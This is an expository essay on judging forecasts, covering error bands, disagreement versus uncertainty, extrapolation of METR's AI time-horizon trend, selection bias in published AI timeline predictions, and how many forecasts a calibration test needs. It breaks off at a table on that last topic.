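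The benchmark has held up fairly well so far. Reifschneider and Tulip compared the committee's forecasts since late 2007 with their RMSE bands and found that 72% of errors for growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation fell within the bands. These shares are close to the expected 70%, but one recession can cause large errors in many overlapping forecasts at once, so there are few independent tests.

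An interval centred on the published number also assumes that the forecaster has no habitual bias. Since the mid-1980s, forecasters have tended to overpredict short-term interest rates. Reifschneider and Tulip nevertheless treat future forecasts as unbiased, arguing that forecasters should learn from their mistakes. That seems too optimistic, given that the error lasted about thirty years. A symmetric interval can also fail when interest rates are close to zero, because they have much more room to rise than to fall. A band of 2.75 points on either side would then include rates that no central bank would set.

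A spread based on past errors is also the same for easy and hard cases. PreventionWeb points out that the width of the hurricane cone does not depend on how erratic the particular storm is. The National Hurricane Center made its Atlantic cone about 4 to 8% smaller in 2026 because it had updated its five-year sample of past errors, so a storm in 2026 gets a narrower cone than an equally unpredictable storm would have had in 2025. The storm's centre should leave the cone about one time in three, but Robbie Berg, who coordinates warnings at the National Hurricane Center, says people were surprised when this happened.

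Another drawback of circles is that they allow as much error in a storm's speed as in its direction. The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* replaces them with ellipses that treat the two kinds of error separately. Such refinements require a large sample. If a forecaster has only nine past errors, splitting them by type leaves too few of each to draw conclusions from.

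### Asking the forecaster for the missing probabilities

A reader who can reach the forecaster can ask for a few quantiles or a histogram, which divides the possible outcomes into intervals and gives each a probability. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters collects histograms, and Engelberg and colleagues used the survey to compare forecasters' single numbers with their probabilities.

A histogram sets limits on the mean and median, though it does not give their exact values. Suppose a respondent gives a 20% chance of growth between 1 and 2%, 50% between 2 and 3%, and 30% between 3 and 4%. If every outcome falls at the lower end of its interval, the mean is 2.1%. If every outcome falls at the upper end, the mean is 3.1%. The median must lie between 2 and 3%, because the cumulative probability passes 50% there. That is also the most likely interval.

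A point forecast of 2.7% is then compatible with all three summaries, and 3.05% could be the mean but not the median. A forecast of 3.4% could be neither, and it lies outside the most likely interval. To be more precise than these bounds allow, an analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution within the intervals. Engelberg and colleagues fitted a triangle where a respondent had used only one or two intervals, because fitting a more flexible curve requires at least three.

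When respondents' point forecasts differed from the centre of their own distributions, they tended to be more favourable than the centre, so a symmetric interval around such a forecast will sit slightly too far towards good news. The mismatch shows that the two answers don't describe the same belief, but it doesn't show which was the more accurate forecast.

Forecasters who state a distribution may still get its width wrong. Psychologists have found that people usually state intervals that are too narrow, often by a wide margin, and Reifschneider and Tulip note that this is also true of experts and of people who have been warned about it. *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) cites evidence that forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey give distributions that are too narrow. It also cites work on the American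 survey that found overconfidence at horizons of a year or more and underconfidence at shorter ones.

In their own analysis of the European survey, Rich and Tracy found that some respondents consistently report wide distributions and others narrow ones. After they allowed for some periods being harder to forecast than others, respondents who reported more uncertainty did not make larger errors in their point forecasts. So a narrow interval from one economist and a wide one from another may reflect lasting differences in how they answer the question more than differences in what they know.

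Readers can use past forecast errors, where they exist, to check the width of a stated interval. An economist might give an 80% interval of half a percentage point either side of a two-year inflation forecast, but the historical RMSE of about 1 point implies about 1.3 points either side. The economist would need a specific reason to expect an error less than half as large as usual. Forecasts of when a technology will first be achieved usually have no such benchmark, so readers have to take the stated interval largely on trust.

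### Why agreement is not certainty

If ten economists forecast inflation of between 1.9 and 2.1%, their agreement is only limited evidence that each of them is confident. In 1987, Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros used the American survey to compare the spread of the point forecasts with the width of each person's distribution, and found only a modest positive association.

The reason is easiest to see by pooling the forecasters' distributions with equal weight. If forecaster $i$ of $N$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the variance of the pooled distribution is

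$$\frac1N\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac1N\sum_i (\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

The total uncertainty in a group of forecasts combines the average uncertainty within each forecaster's distribution with the disagreement between forecasters. Point forecasts show only the disagreement, and the average uncertainty within the distributions can be of any size.

Suppose five forecasters all have the lopsided belief of the running example, but with medians of 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 years. Their means have a standard deviation of 1.2 years, but each forecaster's own distribution has a standard deviation of roughly 13 years. If a newspaper printed the five medians, readers would get the impression that the experts knew the answer to within a year or so.

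Forecasters tend to agree because they work from the same information, and for the same reason they tend to be wrong together. Among the six American forecasters whom Reifschneider and Tulip studied, the correlation between comparable errors typically ranged from 0.85 to 0.98. Since everyone is forecasting the same outcome, the difference between two forecasts equals the difference between their errors. If both forecasters have an RMSE of $s$, no bias and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the typical gap between their forecasts is

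$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With correlations from 0.98 down to 0.85, this is between 20% and 55% of $s$. An RMSE of 2 percentage points for growth would then go with a typical gap of only 0.4 to 1.1 points. (Several of the six forecasts are themselves averages over many people, and individual economists may differ more.)

Later studies have mostly supported the view that disagreement among forecasters is only a modest guide to their uncertainty. Rich and Tracy describe one extension of the 1987 study that found a strong link between the two, but critics objected that it fitted bell curves to histograms with too few intervals. Another study of the same survey found a meaningful link only in periods of low volatility. A British study found little support for using disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty, but a strong correlation after extending the data to include the financial crisis. Rich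 and Tracy reply that a useful stand-in has to work all the time, because someone with only the point forecasts can't tell whether the link currently holds.

Those tests compared group averages, which could hide a link for individuals. Rich and Tracy therefore compared how far each European respondent's forecast was from the others' with that respondent's own stated uncertainty, using one-year forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment. They found little relationship between the two. Disagreement rose and fell for everyone from one survey to the next, while stated uncertainty depended mostly on who was answering.

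Respondents whose forecasts were further from the rest were less accurate on average and later made larger revisions, so it is reasonable to put a wider interval around an outlier's number. When forecasters disagree widely, as surveyed AI researchers do, they cannot all be right. But even when forecasters agree, the reader still needs another source for each one's uncertainty.

### Varying the assumptions of an extrapolation

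Many forecasts come from extending a trend, and a reader can redo the calculation with other reasonable inputs. The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI system has a 50% chance of success. It calls this length the system's time horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

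If the horizon doubles every $D$ days, the time it takes to grow from $h$ hours to a target of $H$ hours is $D \times \log_2(H/h)$. A work-month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings above 12 hours, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings above it. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the fitted trend starts:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time (days) | Days to a work-month | Days to a work-year |
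|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 | 337 | 656 |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 497 | 968 |
| 2019 | 196.5 | 747 | 1,454 |

Counting from February 2026, "AI that can do a month's work" arrives in January 2027 on the fastest trend and in February 2028 on the slowest. If the forecaster meant a year's work, the range is late 2027 to early 2030. These dates all start from the same measurement and use doubling times that METR has published.

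The starting measurement is uncertain too, because METR has a limited number of long tasks. An error of a factor of two in the 12 hours moves every date by one doubling, which is 89 days on the fastest trend and 197 on the slowest. Switching from the fastest trend to the slowest moves the work-month by 410 days. To produce a shift of that size on the fastest trend, the 12 hours would have to be wrong by a factor of about 25, and on the slowest by a factor of about four. So a chart that shows error bars only around the latest measurement can leave out the larger part of the uncertainty. (The doubling times have sampling errors of their own, and some of the difference between them may be due to chance.)

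METR corrected its statistical model in March 2026, which reduced its estimates of recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. On the fastest trend, this delays the projected date of a work-month horizon by about a month. A more serious caveat is that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, as METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). A work-month is more than ten times that limit, so most of the extrapolation covers task lengths at which nobody has yet checked the trend.

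The required success rate is another choice, and forecasters who say that AI "can do" month-long tasks rarely state it. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, but only about 4 hours at 80%. A factor of four is two doublings, or between 177 and 393 days of progress.

Even the slowest row of the table assumes steady exponential growth. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 88.6 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work-year after about 480 days instead of 656, and becomes infinite after 886. If each doubling took longer than the last, the dates would be later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the time horizon, among other measures, to forecast automated coding. It says that people strongly disagree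 about how far the trend will accelerate, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to its automated coding milestone.

A table of alternative dates lacks the probabilities needed for a distribution. The range from 337 to 1,454 days has no stated chance of containing the outcome, and adding another row of assumptions would change the range without any new evidence about AI. An analyst can weight each combination of assumptions and compute quantiles, but the resulting forecast depends mostly on the weights. For example, putting 80% on the trend since 2024 is in effect a forecast that recent progress will continue.

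Economists can check a model's spread against forecasters' past errors. Federal Reserve staff run their economic model many times, each time with shocks drawn at random from those recorded since the late 1960s. Reifschneider and Tulip report that the resulting 70% intervals are similar in width to the ones based on forecasters' actual errors. Both methods rely on the past, so the match is not independent proof, but it shows that the model is not wildly overconfident. This check is not yet possible for time-horizon forecasts, which have not existed long enough to supply a comparable set of errors.

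### Benchmark tasks and real work

Varying the inputs can't correct a trend that measures the wrong thing, which is the technology writer Ramez Naam's main objection. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he compared the METR trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs in their own research work. At 80% success, the AI systems managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company reported because Naam adjusted it for failures that ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools may have caused.

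Naam compared Google's and OpenAI's figures with estimates that convert a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons. The estimates were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of three to four times. Naam attributes much of the problem to benchmarks requiring answers that a computer can mark right or wrong, which favours tidy tasks over the messier ones that make up a working day. He credits METR and *AI 2027* with recognising that such a gap could exist.

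A constant gap would delay the dates without changing the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so an extrapolation from OpenAI's figure would reach a given target between 450 and 990 days later, depending on the doubling time. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing. He reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR extrapolations or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. If he is right, the doubling times are also wrong for this kind of work, and the dates would be much later still.

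The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is widening. Over four months, the fastest METR trend predicts growth by a factor of 2.6 and the slowest by 1.5, so a modest error in either month's figure could change whether the gap appears to be widening. Researchers may also give an AI system harder real tasks as they come to trust it, so its success rate at a given task length could stay flat even if the system had improved. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its tasks the same, but it leaves out the kinds of work that Naam cares about.

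Other company data suggest faster progress. Naam himself reports that METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. The index measures general capability rather than success at researchers' everyday tasks, so it could accelerate while the horizon for real work grew slowly.

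A reader given a bare date taken from the METR trend needs to know what kind of task the forecaster had in mind. If the date is about benchmark tasks, the table above roughly shows the spread. If it is about work inside a company, the date should be more than a year later even on the fastest trend, judging by Naam's figures, and the spread should be wider on the late side because the growth rate for such work is estimated from only a few months of data.

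## Which estimates get published

Forecasters decide whether to state a number, editors decide which numbers to print, and researchers who compile lists of forecasts decide which statements to include. If any of these choices depends on the number itself, the published forecasts will differ systematically from what forecasters as a group believe. This can happen even when every forecaster is sincere and every quotation is accurate.

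AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons to expect that early dates for human-level AI reach the public more often than late ones. AI Impacts is a research project that collects evidence about the future of AI.

### How sincere forecasts become a biased sample

People are more likely to state a belief when they think others don't share it. AI Impacts points out that "homeopathy works" gets more search hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect what most people think. Similarly, someone who expects AI around the time most others do has little reason to write an article saying so. People who expect it unusually early or late have more reason, which can widen the range of published dates without moving its middle.

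The next mechanism favours early dates only. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to worry about it, and so to talk about it, than someone who expects it in a hundred. Publishers probably also prefer more alarming books.

People who compile lists of predictions introduce some of the bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation like a human, before the end of 2029. One collection of AI predictions listed a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor, although both men had bet on the same date. The collection also contained several estimates of "70 years" from a group who apparently had to choose whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later, or never. The compilers recorded the first answer as a prediction and ignored the other two. If the question had been about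 40 years, the same group would have supplied several estimates of "40 years".

A careful compiler can avoid that mistake, but can't list an opinion that nobody expressed. Suppose ten people each write a book about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The writers who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it is part of the world they describe. The others have no reason to bring it up. A compiler who searches the ten books therefore finds five predictions. If we use the middle of each decade, these are 2005, 2015, 2025, 2035 and 2045. Their median is 2025, while the median for all ten writers is 2050.

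In this example, the recorded median depends on which year the books are about. If the same authors had written about 2080, the compiler would have found eight predictions with a median of 2040. Books about 2030 would have produced three predictions with a median of 2015.

People who are very uncertain may also be less likely to publish an estimate. Someone whose answer is "anywhere between 5 and 80 years" may decline to name a date, while a more confident colleague names one. The people who publish forecasts will then be more confident, on average, than the whole group, whether their dates are early or late.

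AI Impacts' fifth mechanism is that optimists are more likely to become experts. This selection happens before anyone makes a forecast, and surveys don't remove it. A later part of this section covers it, after a kind of selection that doesn't require any difference in motives.

### The earliest of many forecasts

Suppose many equally good forecasters scatter around a wait of 20 years, with a log standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of them say something between 12 and 33 years. A journalist looking for a striking headline asks some of them and quotes the earliest date:

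| Forecasters asked | Typical earliest forecast (years) | Typical latest forecast (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 13 | 31 |
| 10 | 9 | 43 |
| 30 | 7 | 56 |
| 100 | 6 | 70 |

A journalist who preferred sceptics could report a forecast of 70 years from the same hundred people. The earliest forecast also gets earlier as a field grows, even if nobody changes their mind. If ten people made forecasts about AI a decade ago and a hundred do now, the earliest forecast would fall from 9 years to 6.

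The figures in the middle column come from $20\,e^{-0.5\,z_n}$, where $z_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of $z_n$ is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes what happens when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because a high estimate is partly due to upward error. With three equally valuable options, the average gap between the chosen option's estimate and its value is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54 times.

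Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that covers options of unequal value too. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ for its estimate. Let $a$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

$$\hat v_a - v_a \;\ge\; \hat v_a - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because $b$ is worth at least as much as $a$, and the second because $a$ has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for $b$ is unbiased, so the left-hand side, which is the disappointment, can't have a negative average.

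Smith and Winkler call equal true values the worst case, in a sense, because even perfect estimates could not separate the options. Forecasts of a single event are always in that position, since there is only one true date. The problem is milder for an editor who asks which of three technologies will arrive first, because the true dates differ and the earliest forecast may well be for the technology that does arrive first. Even this milder problem is larger than first reported. When Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation, the disappointment for three options spaced one standard deviation apart rose from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

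Errors that the forecasters share reduce the effect of selection, which depends on their estimates differing. If every forecaster overlooks the same obstacle, all their dates are too early by a similar amount, and the journalist gains nothing by choosing among them. Correcting for selection therefore only recovers the group's figure of 20 years, which could still be badly wrong.

### Optimists become the experts

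AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes a person's view of AI timelines partly to knowledge and partly to other things, such as general optimism. People who expect fast progress in AI soon are more likely to make a career of it. Among those who do, the ones who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person). A survey that got an answer from every AI researcher would still have this bias, because the selection happened when they chose their careers.

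The evidence comes from a collection of public predictions commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. AI Impacts (2015) published a cleaned version. For predictions made since 2000, it gives these medians for the year from which human-level AI is more likely than not:

| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
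| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The AGI researchers' median is 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. Optimists moving towards the field could explain this gap. AGI researchers might also understand the subject better and have good reasons for their earlier dates, an explanation that AI Impacts says is hard to exclude. The gap could also come from wishful thinking or from a difference in when the two groups made their predictions, which AI Impacts had not checked.

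AI Impacts therefore treats the gap of roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers as a probable upper limit on the selection effect. It nevertheless concludes that predictions collected from these groups are likely to be too early "by roughly decades". That conclusion is stronger than an upper limit can support, especially one based on 29 predictions.

### Comparing public statements with surveys

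Selection by publicity is easier to measure than selection by career, because surveys remove much of it. Survey respondents don't need a surprising claim or a cause to promote, and they usually agree to take part before they see the question about AI dates. If public statements give earlier dates than surveys of similar people, the difference is a rough estimate of the publication bias.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* makes this comparison for seven surveys. In three of them the survey median fell inside the range of comparable statements. The other four allow a direct subtraction:

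| Survey | Median of comparable statements | Median of survey | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts estimates, very roughly, that median predictions from surveys and statements differ by less than a decade. The largest difference, 23 years, is also the least reliable. It comes from comparing the Bainbridge survey with statements by people outside AI and futurism, using a median of 2062 for the statements, although the median for that group since 2000 is 2101. With the 2101 figure, the survey median would be 16 years earlier than the statement median instead of 23 years later. AI Impacts also counted the Kruel interviews as both statements and a survey, which probably makes the two categories look more alike than they are.

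Another problem probably makes the estimate too low. Someone who says "we will have AI by 2060" may think it more likely than not by 2035, and may have named 2060 only because that year was under discussion. The public statements are therefore partly upper limits, and the speakers' medians could be earlier. The surveys more often asked for the median itself.

Early AI predictions show the same pattern. The MIRI collection contains six predictions made before 1980, and all six gave less than the collection's median of 30 years. If early predictors had been no different from later ones, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 64. But according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, a 1970s survey of 63 researchers by the British AI pioneer Donald Michie was apparently more pessimistic than those six statements. The famous predictions from AI's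 early decades therefore probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

All of these measurements describe statements and surveys from before large language models, and expectations have changed a lot since. A gap of "a decade" also means little once many forecasters name dates less than a decade away. If the typical forecast in the example above were 6 years instead of 20, with the same proportional scatter, the earliest of ten would be about 3 years. The gap would then be about three years instead of eleven.

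A newer but cruder comparison uses a 2024 collection by the research group Convergence Analysis, which lists the views of 13 prominent people, mostly from 2021 to 2024, on when human-level or similarly transformative AI will arrive. Eleven of the views include a date or range, and nine of those point to years before 2047. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 2047 was the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. If the prominent people were a random sample of the researchers, about half of their dates should fall before 2047. But they were not matched with the survey's respondents, several are company executives or work on AI risk, and they used different definitions of advanced AI. The comparison is consistent with a bias towards early dates in public statements, but it can't measure the size of that bias.

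The two without a date are the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who have both argued against short timelines without giving a number. An average of dates has to leave them out. Placing both at the late end of the list moves the median only from the sixth of eleven dates to the seventh of thirteen, which is still in the 2030s. The larger unknown is how many people who expect late dates were never prominent enough to be listed.

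### Always twenty years away

Published dates may also cluster at a convenient distance in the future. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this on the original MIRI collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single "median" year. If a predictor gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year. For a range he took the midpoint, rounded down, and for a group of experts he took the median expert's prediction. He did not adjust dates that referred to somewhat weaker or stronger AI. Many statements required judgement. For example, "within thirty years" could mean a range with its midpoint at fifteen years or a deadline at thirty. AI Impacts notes that under such rules "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be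 recorded 50 years apart, although the speakers probably mean much the same thing.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction. The usual explanation is that predictors favor this range because it is close enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to show they were wrong during their current careers. Predictions may also cluster there because twenty is a round number and because the midpoint rule turns "ten to thirty years" into twenty.

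Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. The data don't support it. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 9 would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around that point. AI Impacts later found a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted wait. If the law were true, the correlation would be strongly negative, because older people would predict much shorter waits.

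The paper's most quoted result has not survived. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument, and several people, including Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the supposed divide. Armstrong then supplied a new breakdown by the predictor's field:

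| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ in the direction we would expect if optimists were being selected. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but he called the data "incredibly sparse".

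Cleaning the collection had a fairly small effect on the dates. AI Impacts added a few missing predictions and removed duplicates, survey medians entered as one person's prediction, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries gathered in a biased way, reducing the total from 95 to 65. The mean of Armstrong's dates moved from 2040 to 2046, while the median stayed at 2030. A few bad entries usually have little effect on a median, but it can still be biased if a whole group of forecasters is missing.

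### Pressures towards later dates

Some forecasters have a financial reason to name early dates. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulation of the human brain could be ready within ten years. His Human Brain Project later won a very large grant from the European Union, but the simulation was not ready in time. LeCun has suggested that AI companies stress short timelines out of self-interest. Some sceptics go further and think the case for short timelines is largely a product of such pressures. They add that AI researchers tend to dismiss critics who point out the limits of current methods without proposing a better one, and so listen only to people with a plan for building advanced AI.

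One reply from defenders of short timelines is that many of the people who give early dates work at universities and non-profits and have no product to sell. This only slightly reduces the concern about incentives, because an institute that studies the dangers of a technology also gains attention and funding if the technology seems dangerous and close.

Other pressures favour late dates. AI went through "winters", periods when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much, and many scientists who remember them are wary of sounding like promoters. For much of the field's history, "decades away" was the respectable answer. A professor who gave it and was wrong would have made the same mistake as many colleagues, whereas one who said "five years" risked immediate ridicule, and embarrassment if the prediction failed. A young researcher who hopes to advise a government may also keep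 an unusual opinion private to protect their reputation.

Secrecy can also keep early dates from being published. A researcher who believes that combining two known techniques would quickly lead to powerful AI may decide not to say so, in case someone tries it. Sceptics object that nobody can refute a claim based on secret reasons, and they are right that outsiders should give no weight to an argument they can't examine. But the researcher could still publish a probability distribution and say roughly how much of it rests on the undisclosed argument, without describing the techniques.

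The sceptics' list of incentives also proves little, because someone could write an equally persuasive list for the other side. The survey comparisons are better evidence of the net effect than any account of motives. They suggest that public statements did lean early, by a moderate amount. However, they can't detect a pressure that affects public statements and anonymous answers equally, such as a habit of thought that a whole field has picked up.

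Motives are also a poor guide to who will be right. People who said in 2019 that the public was underrating AI often had money or reputation at stake, and they were right about how useful it would soon become.

### What a selected forecast is still worth

Selection makes a set of published forecasts a poor guide to what forecasters in general believe, but it doesn't make any particular forecast less accurate. In the example of the ten books, the author who expects AI in the 2030s is as likely to be right as before the compiler found the book.

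How a forecaster was chosen affects how much a reader can learn from hearing that they hold such a view. Suppose a reader wants to know whether the typical forecaster expects a wait of 12 years or 20, with the same scatter as before, and hears of one who expects 6 years or less. If the reader picked this forecaster at random, that forecast is strong evidence for 12, because 8.3% of forecasters would give it if the typical forecast were 12 years and 0.8% if it were 20, a ratio of ten to one. But if a journalist searched a hundred forecasters for the earliest date, the evidence is much weaker. The reader would almost certainly hear of such a forecast if the typical one were 12 years, and would still hear of one 55% of the time if it were 20, a ratio of less than two to one.

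So selection weakens the evidence without reversing it. A reader who responds to an early headline by expecting AI later than before has overcorrected. The forecaster may also have given an argument, and the reader can examine it whatever the journalist's reasons for printing it. (Some caution is still in order, since among a hundred forecasters a few will have arguments that are both persuasive and wrong.)

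Records of failed predictions also have a selection problem. In *Cultured Meat Predictions Were Overly Optimistic*, Dullaghan (2021) examined 273 public predictions about meat grown from animal cells, many of them made by the companies developing it. Of the 90 that had come due by his update, 10 were right and the other 80 were all too optimistic. This record gives readers good reason to discount the next announcement from the same companies.

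But it is not a fair measure of all 273. Predictions with early dates come due first, and when a technology is late, they are the most likely to be wrong. The remaining 183 included later dates that could still prove accurate. The same applies to human-level AI. Until it arrives, every prediction that it would exist by now is wrong, and no prediction can yet have proved too late. A scorecard drawn from prominent predictions also reflects which predictions attracted publicity.

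### Correcting for the missing forecasts

A compiler can prevent much of the bias by defining the population before looking at any forecasts. If the population is everyone who published at a particular conference last year, its size is known, so the compiler can at least tell how many people gave no forecast. That count isn't available for "experts who have commented on AI timelines", because that group selected itself.

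The next step is to record negative predictions the same way as positive ones. AI Impacts reads each statement as giving one or both of two dates. "AI will be here by 2050" gives a year from which AI is more likely than not, and "AI won't be here by 2050" gives a year until which it is less likely than not. "AI in about 2045" gives both. In AI Impacts' version of the MIRI collection, the medians of the two kinds of date are 2037 and 2033. For the ten books about 2050, the compiler could write to the five authors who never mentioned AI and ask whether they expect it by then. Five answers of "no" would show that half the group expects AI before 2050 and half after, which gives the true median without any of the late dates.

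A reader who has only the earliest forecast can correct for the selection if they know how many forecasters the journalist asked. With ten forecasters and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the centre of the forecasts is typically 2.16 times the earliest one, so a report of 9.3 years implies a centre of 20 years. Without the number of forecasters, the correction is only rough, because the same 9.3 years implies a centre of about 14 years if it was the earliest of three forecasts and about 33 if it was the earliest of a hundred.

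Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and pulls it towards what one would have expected beforehand. On a scale where errors follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

$$\text{prior} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate} - \text{prior})$$

where $\tau$ is the spread of the true values and $\sigma$ is the typical error of an estimate. Suppose an editor is comparing many technologies, whose true waits scatter around 20 years with a log standard deviation of 0.5, and the forecasts have errors of the same size. The fraction is then one half. A forecast of 9 years moves halfway to 20 on the log scale, which gives about 13 years. When the calculation uses the right values, the technology that looks most imminent no longer disappoints on average.

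Ben-Haim asks where those values would come from. One answer is a hierarchical model, which estimates the spread of the true values from the whole set of estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach and that the post's author published a similar analysis a year later. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version of this correction removed more bias than existing methods, both in simulations and on real data at Meta. A company like Meta can keep its unremarkable results as well as its striking ones, but someone who collects forecasts from newspapers has only the striking ones and can't estimate the spread of the rest from them.

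The remaining option is to model who doesn't publish. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 40 expect human-level AI within 20 years and 60 expect it later. Half of the first group publish a forecast, but only a tenth of the second do. Someone compiling the published forecasts would find 20 early ones and 6 late ones, and report that 77% of researchers expect human-level AI within 20 years. If they know the two publication rates, they can count each early forecast twice and each late one ten times, which restores the 40 and the 60. This weighting fails if nobody in a group publishes, because there is no forecast to multiply.

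The compiler seldom knows the publication rates. Without them, the compiler can say only that 20 researchers expect AI within 20 years, 6 expect it later and 74 have not said, so the share who expect it within 20 years could be anywhere from 20% to 94%. A small survey narrows this range. If the compiler picks 20 of the 74 silent researchers at random, and 5 of them expect AI within 20 years, the estimate for the whole field is $20 + 74 \times 5/20 = 38.5$ out of 100, close to the true 40.

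## Judging forecasters who have no calibration record

Even after allowing for how a forecast came to be published, a reader still has to decide how far to trust the forecaster. Readers can check a weather forecaster against thousands of past forecasts, but someone who names a year for human-level AI has no comparable record, because the event can happen only once and hasn't happened yet.

### How many forecasts a calibration test needs

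Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval for one event and the outcome falls outside it. A well-calibrated forecaster misses one time in five, while an overconfident one whose "80%" intervals contain only 60% of outcomes misses two times in five. A reader who thought the forecaster equally likely to be either should now put the chance of overconfidence at two-thirds. If the outcome had fallen inside the interval, the chance would be 43%.

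A date alone is even less informative. The forecaster in the running example publishes "6 years" but believes there is an 11% chance that the wait will be more than 20 years. If the event takes 20 years, her published forecast is off by 14 years, even though her beliefs may have been perfectly calibrated.

A proper test needs many forecasts. A common standard allows a 5% risk of condemning a calibrated forecaster and asks for an 80% chance of catching the overconfident one. The number of independent forecasts is then about

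$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+0.842\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.8-0.6}\right)^2 \approx 29$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard bell curve that match the 5% and the 80%. In practice, the evaluator would call the forecaster overconfident after ten or more misses out of 29. A calibrated forecaster misses that often 5% of the time, and the overconfident one 79% of the time. Milder overconfidence takes much longer to detect:

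| Share of outcomes the "80%" intervals really contain | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 70% | 109 |

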